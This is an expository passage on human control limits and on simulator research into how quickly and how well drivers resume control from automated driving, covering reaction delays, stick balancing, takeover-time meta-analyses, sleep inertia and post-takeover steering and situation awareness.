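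The steering wheel still works, but most drivers can't steer out of the spin. They have a better chance if they release the brake, or limit the swing until the car stops, since the car becomes less unstable as it slows. In a track test, Allen and colleagues asked drivers to stop within 180 feet (55 metres) from the same speed. The cars ended up furthest out of line when the brakes were set to lock the rear wheels most readily.

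### The shortest stick a person can balance

Balancing a stick upright is a harder version of the same problem, because the person has to respond to both the lean and the speed at which it is changing. Short sticks are more difficult because they fall faster. For a uniform rod of length *L* that pivots at its base, a small lean φ grows according to φ″ = aφ, where a = 3g/(2L), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and each prime mark means a rate of change. With delayed corrections of strength *p* for the lean and *d* for its speed, this becomes

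φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ)

Close to the limit, the stick moves slowly compared with the delay, so its present motion gives a good estimate of what the person saw: φ(t − τ) ≈ φ − τφ′ + ½τ²φ″, and φ′(t − τ) ≈ φ′ − τφ″. Substituting these gives

(1 − dτ + ½pτ²)φ″ + (d − pτ)φ′ + (p − a)φ = 0

The stick returns to upright only if all three brackets are positive. The last one requires *p* to be greater than *a*, and the middle one requires *d* to be greater than pτ. With both conditions in place, the first bracket can be positive only if ½aτ² is less than 1. Since a = 3g/(2L), this means

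L > 3gτ²/4

*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the same minimum stick length from an exact analysis. For a delay of 0.27 seconds, the minimum is 54 centimetres. It grows with the square of the delay, so an extra 0.2 seconds would triple it to 1.6 metres.

The researchers tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. The screen and software added a delay of 122 ms, and the researchers added up to 300 ms more in steps of 50 ms. To find each person's own delay, they made the stick disappear for half a second and timed the first correction after it came back, which took 270 ms on average. At each delay, they shortened the stick until the person could no longer keep it within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in any of five attempts.

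The length of the shortest stick a person could balance grew roughly with the square of their delay, with a good fit for 21 of the 27 people. Everyone needed a stick longer than the formula's minimum. Kovacs and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging the stick's movement and in moving the hand. At the minimum, only one combination of *p* and *d* works, so any error makes the stick fall. These people were also on their first day of practice, and had learned enough for the delay to limit them in the predicted way but not enough to come close to the minimum.

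### Preview and prediction

The limits described so far apply to people who can respond only to an error that already exists. Drivers can usually do better because they see the road ahead. A driver who sees a bend three seconds away can time the steering to begin where the bend does, so a delay of 0.14 seconds has no effect. Steering planned from the shape of the road also can't cause growing swings, because it doesn't depend on the error. The delay still limits how well the driver can correct for a gust of wind or a patch of ice.

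Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) report in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* that people track better when the screen shows the target and the line separately, and also when it shows where the target will go next. They add that the crossover model is valid only for screens that show only the error, and that no equally general model exists for the richer ones. Even when the screen shows only the error, people learn a slow, repeating wave and start to move ahead of it.

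People can also compensate for delay by predicting, even when they can't see what is coming. A person who remembers their own recent movements can work out where the system is now from where it was τ seconds ago. In the unstable system above, the present error is e^(λτ) times the old one, plus the effect of the corrections made since. Someone who knew these quantities exactly could keep the system stable even with λτ above 1. But any misjudgement of the old error grows by the same factor, which is 2.7 when λτ is 1 and 7.4 when it is 2. In the stick-balancing experiment, some people moved before the stick reappeared, although the researchers had told them not to, which hints that they were predicting in this way.

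A driver who has just looked up from a book has seen little of the road and has no recent steering to remember. Until that changes, the driver must mainly correct errors after they appear.

### Continuous control or separate bursts

In the crossover model, people correct continuously. The psychologists Kenneth Craik and Margaret Vince proposed in the 1940s that people instead act in bursts, two or three times a second, and carry out each burst without using new information. This idea, called intermittent control, extends the psychological refractory period, the delay before a second response, from single key presses to continuous movement.

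van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, looked for this wait in thirteen people who used a joystick to make one dot follow another. The target dot jumped sideways twice, at unpredictable intervals. If people corrected continuously with a fixed delay, they would respond to both jumps equally fast. In fact they responded later to the second jump when it came soon after the first. The effect lasted for intervals of up to 250 ms when the joystick set the dot's position, 350 ms when it set its speed and 550 ms when it set its acceleration. Making the system unstable did not change this.

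But when the joystick set speed or acceleration, the extra wait appeared only if the second jump reversed the direction of the first. People may need the time to stop one movement and plan one in the opposite direction. A lane change involves such a reversal, although a driver can plan both movements in advance.

Van de Kamp and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ian Loram, in which people controlled an unstable system by tapping the joystick gently instead of holding it. They preferred about two taps a second, and coped better with unexpected changes than when they held the joystick. This shows that intermittent control can work well, but it does not prove that people use it when their hand stays on the joystick.

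Waiting between corrections may help people cope with delay. Yoshikawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, point out that a leaning stick already moving towards upright at the right speed will get close to upright without help. A person who does nothing in those moments avoids correcting based on old information.

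The case for continuous control is that it accounts for many tracking measurements with very few parameters. *What is the contribution of voluntary and reflex processes to sensorimotor control*, a study of balance, calls continuous delayed feedback a widely supported account, though its own results favour control in bursts. It also notes that the refractory wait disappears when people can predict the signals. But the fits behind the crossover model average over long stretches of tracking, and muscles and limbs smooth out sudden commands, so a series of bursts could look continuous in such data. Even McRuer and Krendel remark that a pilot's movements become more pulse-like when the task requires lead.

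Task difficulty also seems to affect whether people make corrections in bursts. Lupu (2010), in *Human Strategies in the Control of Time Critical Unstable Systems*, had seven people balance a long simulated pendulum with added delays of up to 500 ms. With no added delay, their movements were fairly smooth. As the delay grew, most of them made larger, more sudden and less frequent movements, and the pendulum swung further. The evidence for bursts is strongest when events are unpredictable or the task is hard, as in many takeovers. In those conditions, τ is better understood as an average. A driver who has just started one correction may take a third to half a second longer than that average to reverse it.

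### Practised people and sudden changes

Both accounts mostly describe people who are already controlling a system they know. *Fundamental Issues in Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2016) argues that the theory works well only for a highly trained person doing an unchanging task without preview. Researchers train people until they stop improving, hold conditions constant and average the results over the whole run. These methods remove the learning and adaptation that matter most outside the laboratory. Mulder and colleagues want models whose parameters can change from moment to moment.

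According to Allen and colleagues, when a system changes without warning, people at first go on controlling it as if it were the old one. People then detect the change, work out how the new system behaves and adopt a suitable way of controlling it, which they finally refine. Detection alone typically takes 0.5 to 3 seconds in the laboratory, and several seconds for more complicated systems. That is far too long for the car with locked rear wheels. With a time constant of 0.27 seconds, a heading error of 1 degree grows to about 6 degrees in half a second and, if the formula still held at such angles, to about 40 degrees in one second.

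van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, tested detection in a flight simulator. Six students kept a simulated aircraft's nose on target while the stick changed, partway through each run, from controlling roughly the speed of the nose to controlling roughly its acceleration. They knew that a change might come and had practised with both versions. Even so, the median time before they pressed a button to report it was 6.6 seconds. Some took more than 40 seconds, and in one of the 96 runs the student never noticed.

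The students kept control in the meantime. In many runs they began responding to how fast the error was changing, as the new system required, well before they pressed the button. In earlier experiments that van Ham reviews, full adaptation took two to five seconds. The time at which a driver reports noticing a change is therefore a poor measure of when the driver adapted to it. But these students had a hand on the stick and their eyes on the error throughout, so they immediately learned something about the new system from each mistake.

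A driver who takes over from automation may have to adapt in the same way, even if nothing in the car has changed. Suppose the driver last steered by hand at 60 km/h and gets control back at 120. By simple geometry, the same steering wheel movement changes the car's heading twice as fast. If the driver had been steering with the crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and the 0.18-second delay found in the tracking experiments, and kept steering the same way, the crossover frequency would double to 9.5, above the stability limit of 8.7. This example exaggerates the danger, because real cars usually turn somewhat less sharply at high speed than this geometry implies and most drivers notice how fast they are going. Still, a driver with normal reflexes can steer too hard after a takeover, and will need a few corrections to learn how the car responds.

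## Simulator experiments on how long drivers take to resume control

A driver who has handed control to the automation may be typing, turned towards the back seat or asleep when the takeover request comes. To measure how long such drivers take to resume control, researchers put volunteers in a simulator, let the automation drive and then issue a takeover request. Average takeover times in these experiments range from under one second to almost twenty. Physical limits explain only part of this range, because takeover time also depends on what the driver is holding, whether the driver expects the request and how much time seems to be available.

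### The blocked-lane experiment

Gold and colleagues' 2013 blocked-lane scene became a model for later experiments. Their drivers were 32 BMW employees with an average age of just under 28. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. The drivers worked on a visual task in 30-second bursts, on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console, and the researchers showed them a graph of their score to encourage them to concentrate. The tone sounded after about 14 minutes, while the driver was doing the task. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. Each driver met the blocked lane only once, so nobody could get faster with practice.

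The mean takeover time, measured to the first braking or steering input, was 2.10 seconds with a 5-second time budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. This left drivers an average of 2.90 and 4.11 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. With the longer budget, they took about 0.8 seconds longer to act and still had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

These means come from 28 people. The researchers excluded the other four because eye tracking showed they had paid more attention to the scene outside. Excluding them suits a worst-case test, but real traffic will include drivers who happen to look up.

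A separate group drove the same road by hand, without a warning tone. Those who had 5 seconds acted after 1.23 seconds on average, nearly 0.9 seconds sooner than the drivers in the automated car. That average comes from only four drivers, because the researchers left out a fifth driver who had acted before the crash came into view.

Drivers given five seconds responded faster but less carefully than those given seven. They braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three of the 15 stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Accelerations in both automated groups were two to three times as high as among people driving by hand, but the difference between the two automated groups was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that absorbed drivers respond more roughly than attentive ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that two extra seconds make their responses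 smoother.

### What 129 experiments have in common

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. All but five of the experiments used simulators. They extracted 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition that an experiment reported. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Each average counted equally, regardless of how many participants it covered. Where an experiment reported only a median, they multiplied it by 1.123 to estimate the mean.

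Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways, one of which was to compare conditions within the same experiment. If a laboratory tests drivers with and without a phone and keeps everything else the same, the phone must be the cause of any difference. The researchers averaged such differences for 21 kinds of comparison, each covering 4 to 17 experiments.

They also looked for correlations across all the experiments, which uses far more data but makes it harder to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Within experiments, a takeover request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across experiments, however, drivers who received a request took longer on average (2.75 seconds) than those who did not (2.40 seconds), probably because experiments without a request tended to involve Level 2 systems, whose drivers had to watch the road anyway.

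Finally, they fitted a statistical model that uses all the data but allows for each experiment being generally fast or slow:

ln *T* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *s* + *e*

*T* is the average takeover time in seconds. Each *x* is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't, and its *b* is the size of the effect. The term *s* is specific to the experiment, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. For example, a Level 3 car might sound a takeover request in an urgent situation when the driver has been doing a visual task with free hands. The terms are then 1.062 (the constant *a*), 0.285 (Level 3), −0.213 (sound), 0.098 (visual task) and −0.466 (high urgency). They add up to 0.766, which is the natural logarithm of *T*, so *T* is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.231 to the sum, which multiplies the time by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds.

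| Condition | Average change within experiments | Multiplier in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | 1.59 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 1.26 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | not included |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | 1.20 |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | 1.10 |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | not included |
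| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Audible instead of purely visual request | −1.41 s | 0.81 |
| Vibration instead of purely visual request | −1.41 s | 0.84 |

The within-experiment figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer experiments, so they are less certain than the rest.

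The multipliers compound when ordinary circumstances occur together. If the driver in the urgent example is holding a device and also has to allow for other traffic, the model predicts a takeover time of 3.25 seconds, or 5.2 seconds if the urgency is low.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of 70. When Zhang and colleagues compared different experiments, older groups were somewhat slower, but older people had also taken part in different kinds of experiment from younger people.

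Much of the variance remains unexplained, and unidentified differences between experiments account for more than three times as much of this remainder as differences within them. By the model's estimate, takeover times in an experiment one standard deviation above the average would be about 45% longer than in a typical one under the same listed conditions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that speed, the intensity of the signal and the drivers' fatigue may be among the causes. A figure from a single experiment may therefore be quite wrong for another car, even if the two situations look alike.

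### Full hands, turned bodies and missed signals

Many of the delays come from the driver's hands and posture. The slowest example of this kind in Jarosch, Gold and colleagues' review *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* comes from a real car in which a person secretly acted as the automation. Drivers who turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to resume control, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who stayed facing forwards. In the same series of drives, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, and people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds.

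Full hands delay steering more than braking. In one experiment, drivers reading an article on a handheld tablet took 2.8 seconds to resume control when they had to steer, compared with 2.25 seconds for those reading from a mounted tablet. When they had to brake, the difference was only 0.2 seconds. In another experiment, drivers sorting shapes with their hands in a bag were delayed by about 0.7 seconds when they had to change lanes, but not when they had to stop. A driver holding a tablet can therefore still have time to brake when it is too late to swerve.

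This may also explain why holding a device appears to delay drivers by 1.33 seconds in direct comparisons but only 0.56 seconds in the model's urgent example. Jarosch and colleagues find that the effect is larger when the situation is less urgent. People with time may put a magazine away, whereas people in a hurry can drop it or brake with it still in their hands.

The evidence on visual tasks is less consistent. Tetris players looked at the road about 2 seconds later than people listening to an audiobook, but they were not significantly slower to touch the wheel or switch off the automation. A visual task matters much more if it causes the driver to miss the request. In an experiment with requests shown only as an image, late detection raised the 95th percentile of reaction time from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds, which is a bigger safety problem than the fraction of a second that the average driver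 loses.

A demanding mental task can either hinder or help a driver who has to resume control. Jarosch and colleagues describe several experiments in which such a task made no significant difference, and one in which people on a phone call braked faster than people with nothing to do. They suggest that the task can take up attention a driver needs for the road, but can also keep a bored driver alert.

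Most of these experiments took place on motorways. *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared motorways with city streets. Eighteen people in a simulator each took over six times, after listening to music, watching videos or reading news and summarising it aloud. They were slower in the city by about 0.7 standard deviations, and slower after reading than after music by about 0.5. But invalid data left only 12 people in both comparisons, and the researchers timed the responses by hand from video. In the city, people were slightly faster after reading than after watching videos. The slower responses in the city fit the pooled finding that traffic slows takeovers, but the study is too small to give a reliable number of seconds for city driving.

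### Drivers who have more time take more time

Takeover times are hard to interpret because drivers adjust them to the time available. In a review of 25 experiments, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found these averages for the four most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Takeover buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
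| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The drivers given 7 seconds were probably as capable as those given 3, but they used the extra time to look in the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues apply Summala's distinction, originally made for ordinary braking, between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Takeover time depends on both.

At one extreme, the car in an experiment by Politis and colleagues counted down for 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. This doesn't mean that a driver needs 20 seconds. At the other extreme, people who had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared did so after 0.87 seconds, but they had almost nothing to work out.

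In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked them either to resume control or to hand it back. They faced no obstacle or deadline and were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. Drivers had nothing else to do in one condition and read *National Geographic* in another.

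In Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they were not reading a magazine and 6.1 seconds when they were. The longest times were 25.8 seconds without the magazine and 21.0 seconds with it. Across the earlier experiments, most of which involved urgent takeovers, the median was 2.5 seconds. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that time pressure makes a difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the task.

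Choice explains only part of that difference. In Eriksson's simulator, drivers could switch off the automation only by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, which is slower than braking or turning the wheel. Eriksson later repeated the test on English motorways with 12 people in a Tesla, who could resume control with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk. Their median time was 3.1 seconds, about 1.5 seconds shorter than in the simulator. The different controls may explain much of the improvement, although the Tesla drivers also had extra training and were on a real road.

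Drivers can resume control faster when it is urgent, but not always fast enough. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues that the thesis reviews, drivers with 30 seconds' warning took 8.7 seconds to resume control on one occasion and 6.8 on another. With only 2 seconds' warning, they took 4.3 seconds on average.

A driver who takes over slowly when there is no deadline may have been able to act sooner. A fast takeover in an emergency doesn't show that the driver understood the scene before acting, or would have managed equally well after a few more minutes of reading. Drivers' choices about when to act may also explain why no effect of age was found. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers, whose simple reactions are slower, may take over promptly out of caution even when there is no hurry. If so, older and younger drivers could have equal takeover times despite differing in how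 fast they can respond.

Another approach is to ask drivers how much time they want. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in Delft that gave drivers 7 seconds' warning. A questionnaire asked them how much time they would have preferred for steering around a crash safely and comfortably, from 10 seconds less to 10 seconds more. The answers can show whether a time budget feels adequate, but drivers may still manage with less time than they would like.

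### Fixing the window and counting failures

Researchers can test how quickly drivers resume control by setting a deadline and counting how many miss it. *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, by Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, used this method for traffic jams, where the first Level 3 systems were due to operate. It tested 50 drivers in a full-size Toyota on a moving platform in Iowa. While the car travelled at about 22 mph (35 km/h), most of them sorted emails on a phone, with pay that depended on their performance. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stopped car or roadworks.

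The researchers defined the transition window as the time from the takeover request until the car began to brake by itself. It started at 7.5 seconds, then became shorter after each success and longer after each failure. The changes shrank from 1.6 seconds to 0.1 over six events of each kind. A takeover counted as successful if the driver began braking or steering with at least 4.6 seconds left before a collision. The researchers took this threshold from a comparison group who had watched the road throughout.

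Most drivers finished with a window of 4 to 5 seconds. The 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds, and a few drivers needed more. The reductions added up to 3.1 seconds, so a driver who succeeded every time would finish at 4.4 seconds, and the experiment could not show whether the quickest drivers needed less than that.

Where the driver was looking made the greatest difference. Drivers who were looking at the road when the obstacle appeared nearly always succeeded, even with the shortest windows. Those looking down at the phone succeeded only about half the time. Their success rate rose to 82% with windows of 7 to 7.5 seconds but never exceeded 65% with shorter ones. The longest windows came at the start, when drivers had the least practice, so extra time may help more than these figures suggest. However, drivers chose when to look up, and those who did so often may have been more careful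 in other ways too.

Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, combined several of these simulator studies to study routine handovers. Some drivers failed to resume control with transition windows of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. Failures were most common at 4 seconds, but drivers also did worse with 10 seconds than with 6, 8 or 15.

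Differences between the studies might explain this odd result. Drivers given a longer window may also have felt free to finish what they were doing. Gaspar and colleagues' other findings fit that idea. At every window length, drivers who looked up and put a hand on the wheel early were more likely to succeed, and successful drivers had usually begun to respond within a few seconds even when they had much longer.

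Designers can split a takeover request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 people approaching motorway exits in a simulator. One version of the car issued a single request. The other gave information about the exit, then a warning and finally a command to take over, using speech, moving images or both. With the staged request, people looked at the road and took over sooner, and needed less time to prepare. The benefit was greatest for those who waited for the final command before acting, presumably because they had used the earlier stages to prepare mentally. Staging requires a handover that can be predicted well in advance, so it works for a motorway exit but not for a crash that has just come into view.

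### Tired and sleeping drivers

Keeping the eyes closed before a request adds about 1.2 seconds to takeover time, according to the few experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. Sleep has a larger effect. Level 3 drivers are not allowed to sleep, but they can nod off anyway. A Level 4 system, which can bring the car to safety without help, might allow the driver to nap on purpose.

People are groggy for a while after waking, a state called sleep inertia. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) tested drivers who had been in stable sleep, as confirmed by their brain activity, and found that they made driving errors when they took over. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking passengers, summarises two of Wörle's experiments, in which sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds. Sixty seconds appeared to be enough time for a takeover, but people given 15 seconds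 drove significantly worse.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* compares drivers who woke from different stages of sleep with drivers who were already awake when the alarm went off. Takeover times increased most clearly after the lightest stage, with only an uncertain trend after the two deeper ones, but drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages. Someone who has just woken from deep sleep may therefore take the wheel fairly quickly but drive badly, and measuring only the time to the first input would miss the poor driving. Nap length made little difference.

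Drivers who have been asleep take far longer to resume control when they have no deadline. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), nine people made 33 simulated drives and took over after a nap whenever they felt ready, which took minutes. Like the experiment with the 60-second countdown, this one measured how long people choose to take, and nine people are too few to show the full range. But the results suggest that people want more than a minute when they can decide for themselves, even though a minute appears to be enough under pressure.

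Tired drivers who are still awake do better. UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, tested them in *Tiredness and level 3 – automated driving*. It planned four groups of 15 people in a simulator in Braunschweig. Two groups were sleep-deprived and two had slept normally, and one group of each kind drove manually while the other used the automation. UDV started the test event for sleep-deprived drivers once they showed signs of tiredness, such as closing their eyes for about a second. For well-rested drivers, it started the event after about an hour.

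Tired drivers who had enough warning coped with the event about as well as people who had been driving by hand. UDV judged 12 to 15 seconds sufficient for most drivers after a long drive. It also found that people with nothing to do tire quickly, and recommended limiting automated drives without any other activity to 15 minutes. A phone or a film therefore helps to keep the driver awake, although it takes their eyes off the road.

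### Failures without a request

When the automation fails without a takeover request, the driver first has to notice the failure. In an experiment that *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites, the automation switched off without warning, and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. The review concludes that watching the road does not guarantee a timely response.

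Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the automation disengaged without an advance request for the driver to take over. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 to 500 metres in that time.

A takeover request helps even if it comes at the last moment. In an experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, the automation issued a request and switched off simultaneously because the lane markings had disappeared or there was a bend or roadworks ahead. Drivers took 6.9 seconds on average to resume control. The car was travelling at only 50 km/h and would not have crossed the lane markings for about 13 seconds, so the average driver had about 6 seconds to spare. At a higher speed or on a tighter bend, the same response could have been too late.

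Silent failures are also difficult to time. If a car under automation drifts gradually out of its lane, the researcher has to decide when the driver should have noticed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driving on real roads, measures backwards from the moment the system disengaged, because many interventions in Level 2 cars happen without a takeover request to measure from.

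### What simulators leave out

Volunteers in a simulator are better prepared than most car owners will be. In 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments, each person took part in more than one condition. People are about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In the *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* experiment, drivers practiced for ten minutes and then took over nine times, each time 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started driving. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months may have forgotten what the takeover tone means.

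Drivers might respond faster on a real road than in a simulator, because a person who cannot be hurt has less reason to hurry. Eriksson's faster times in the Tesla are consistent with this, though those drivers had a safety driver beside them and knew that requests would keep coming. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simulator experiments probably show correctly what makes people faster or slower, but may not give the correct number of seconds. Practice makes the experimental times too short and the lack of danger may make them too long, so nobody can correct the figures by adding or subtracting a constant.

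The quality of the simulator seems to matter less. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, sorted 36 papers into groups with similar set-ups. They found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no non-driving task. Zhang and colleagues' model, which separates these two features, shows no significant effect of the simulator, so the lack of a non-driving task is the more likely reason.

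The most serious gap is in data on the slowest drivers. Many experiments report only a mean, and some, like the braking tests, leave out people who never responded. The mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are, because experiments with longer means also tend to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). But Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremely rare responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much warning is safe. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

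Some drivers may take much longer than average to resume control, as the seven-second group in the blocked-lane experiment illustrates. Their first deliberate steering came after 3.65 seconds on average, with more than 3 seconds to spare, but the standard deviation was 1.33 seconds. If the times follow the same kind of skewed curve as braking times, the 95th percentile is 6.1 seconds, and about one driver in 45 would first turn the wheel after the full 7 seconds. With at most 13 people, the group could easily have included no such driver.

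## Experiments on how well people drive after taking over

A driver who brakes or steers before the time budget runs out has taken over in time, but may not yet have the car under control. The driver may still not know which cars are nearby, or may turn the wheel too far. Takeover time doesn't measure either problem, so some researchers have also studied how people drive after taking over.

### How long steering takes to settle

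Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied drivers' first minute of manual driving after the automation switched off. As mentioned earlier, these drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. They sat in a Jaguar inside a projection dome in Leeds while the automation drove along a gently curving simulated motorway at up to 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off after six minutes and became available again a minute later. In another, it switched off when eye-tracking cameras showed that the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds.

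The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into 5-second slices. For each slice, they calculated the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, which measures how much it wandered within its lane, and the strength of quick steering corrections (0.3 to 0.6 cycles per second) relative to all other steering.

Both figures were low for the first 10 seconds, then rose sharply, and levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

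The figures were low at the start because the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane and the drivers were making few corrections, so the low figures don't indicate good driving. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds as the time people needed to resume control, and the burst of corrections afterwards as exaggerated steering. If they are right, steering was worst 10 to 15 seconds after the handoff, long after most experiments on takeover time have stopped measuring.

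Drivers did better when they could expect the switch-off. When the automation switched off at six-minute intervals, they kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road afterward. When it switched off because they were looking away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

Forty-six people took part in the study behind the 40-second figure, but some data were missing, and the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that only 20 people contributed to the lane position result and 24 to the steering result. The analysis also did not compare their steering after takeover with their steering during a long manual drive, so it shows when the measurements stopped changing, which may not be when driving returned to normal.

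Others have found much shorter times. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, cite a test on public roads in which all drivers resumed control safely and steadied their driving within 5 seconds. Neither group had to avoid anything while steadying their driving, so a harder situation can't explain the difference. The two teams may have defined steady driving differently, or drivers may have been more alert on a real road.

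### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

A driver who has been reading also has to see what is around the car, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Psychologists call this situation awareness.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how quickly people become aware of the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway from the viewpoint of a driver in the middle lane, with mirrors. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. When it ended, people placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. Two groups saw videos that ended with the same scene but began at different moments, so the researchers could separate the effect of viewing time from that of the scene's difficulty.

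| What people had to reproduce | Viewing time after which accuracy stopped clearly improving |
|---|---|
| The lane each car was in | 3 s |
| The number of cars | 7 s |
| The cars' positions | 12 s |
| The cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |

People take longest to judge other cars' speed because they have to find each car first and then track how its position changes. Their eye movements fit this explanation. Early in a video, they looked at the mirrors about as much as at the road ahead, and later they switched between the two less often.

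The test was hard partly because no car was more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower than the viewer's own. A driver would probably take less time to notice a car approaching at a much higher speed. Drivers also don't need to remember six cars to change lanes, since most of what matters is in the lane they are moving into. However, the viewers only had to watch, whereas a driver taking over must also find the pedals and steer.

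People judged their own awareness poorly. Those who felt they had too little time were not measurably less accurate than those who felt they had enough. This is a problem for questionnaires that ask drivers how much warning they would like, such as the one in Delft, because drivers may be satisfied before they know enough.

In the blocked-lane experiment, drivers with 7 seconds' warning first steered after 3.65 seconds on average. That was long enough to learn which lanes the other cars were in, but not how far away they were or how fast they were approaching, even if the drivers had spent all of it looking at the traffic. They had time to swerve, but may not have had time to find out first whether the next lane was safe.

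Asking drivers to recall cars tests their memory as much as their understanding. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) measured whether people look at places where a danger might be hiding, which is closer to real driving. One such latent hazard is a crosswalk beside bushes that could conceal a pedestrian. A driver who glances at the bushes has probably understood the risk, even if nobody steps out.

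In a simulator experiment, drivers did another task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, while a comparison group drove by hand throughout. Eye tracking showed that the comparison group detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group given 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

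A follow-up appears to support a shorter time. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) alerted 21 young drivers to a hazard 6 seconds in advance. Before the alert, the drivers played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or did nothing. Solitaire and reading took their eyes off the road far more, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often drivers anticipated the hazard, and concluded that 6 seconds is enough.

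That conclusion doesn't follow. The drivers with nothing to do had also been riding under automation and had the same 6 seconds. If 6 seconds is too short for anyone who has not been driving, drivers in all four conditions would perform poorly, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. With 21 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the tasks. The earlier experiment has the better comparison group, so 8 seconds is the safer estimate for hazards of this kind.

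### A car that steers differently from before

A driver who knows where to steer can still turn the wheel by the wrong amount, for instance if they last steered at a much lower speed. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested what happens when a car's response to steering changes while the driver is not steering.

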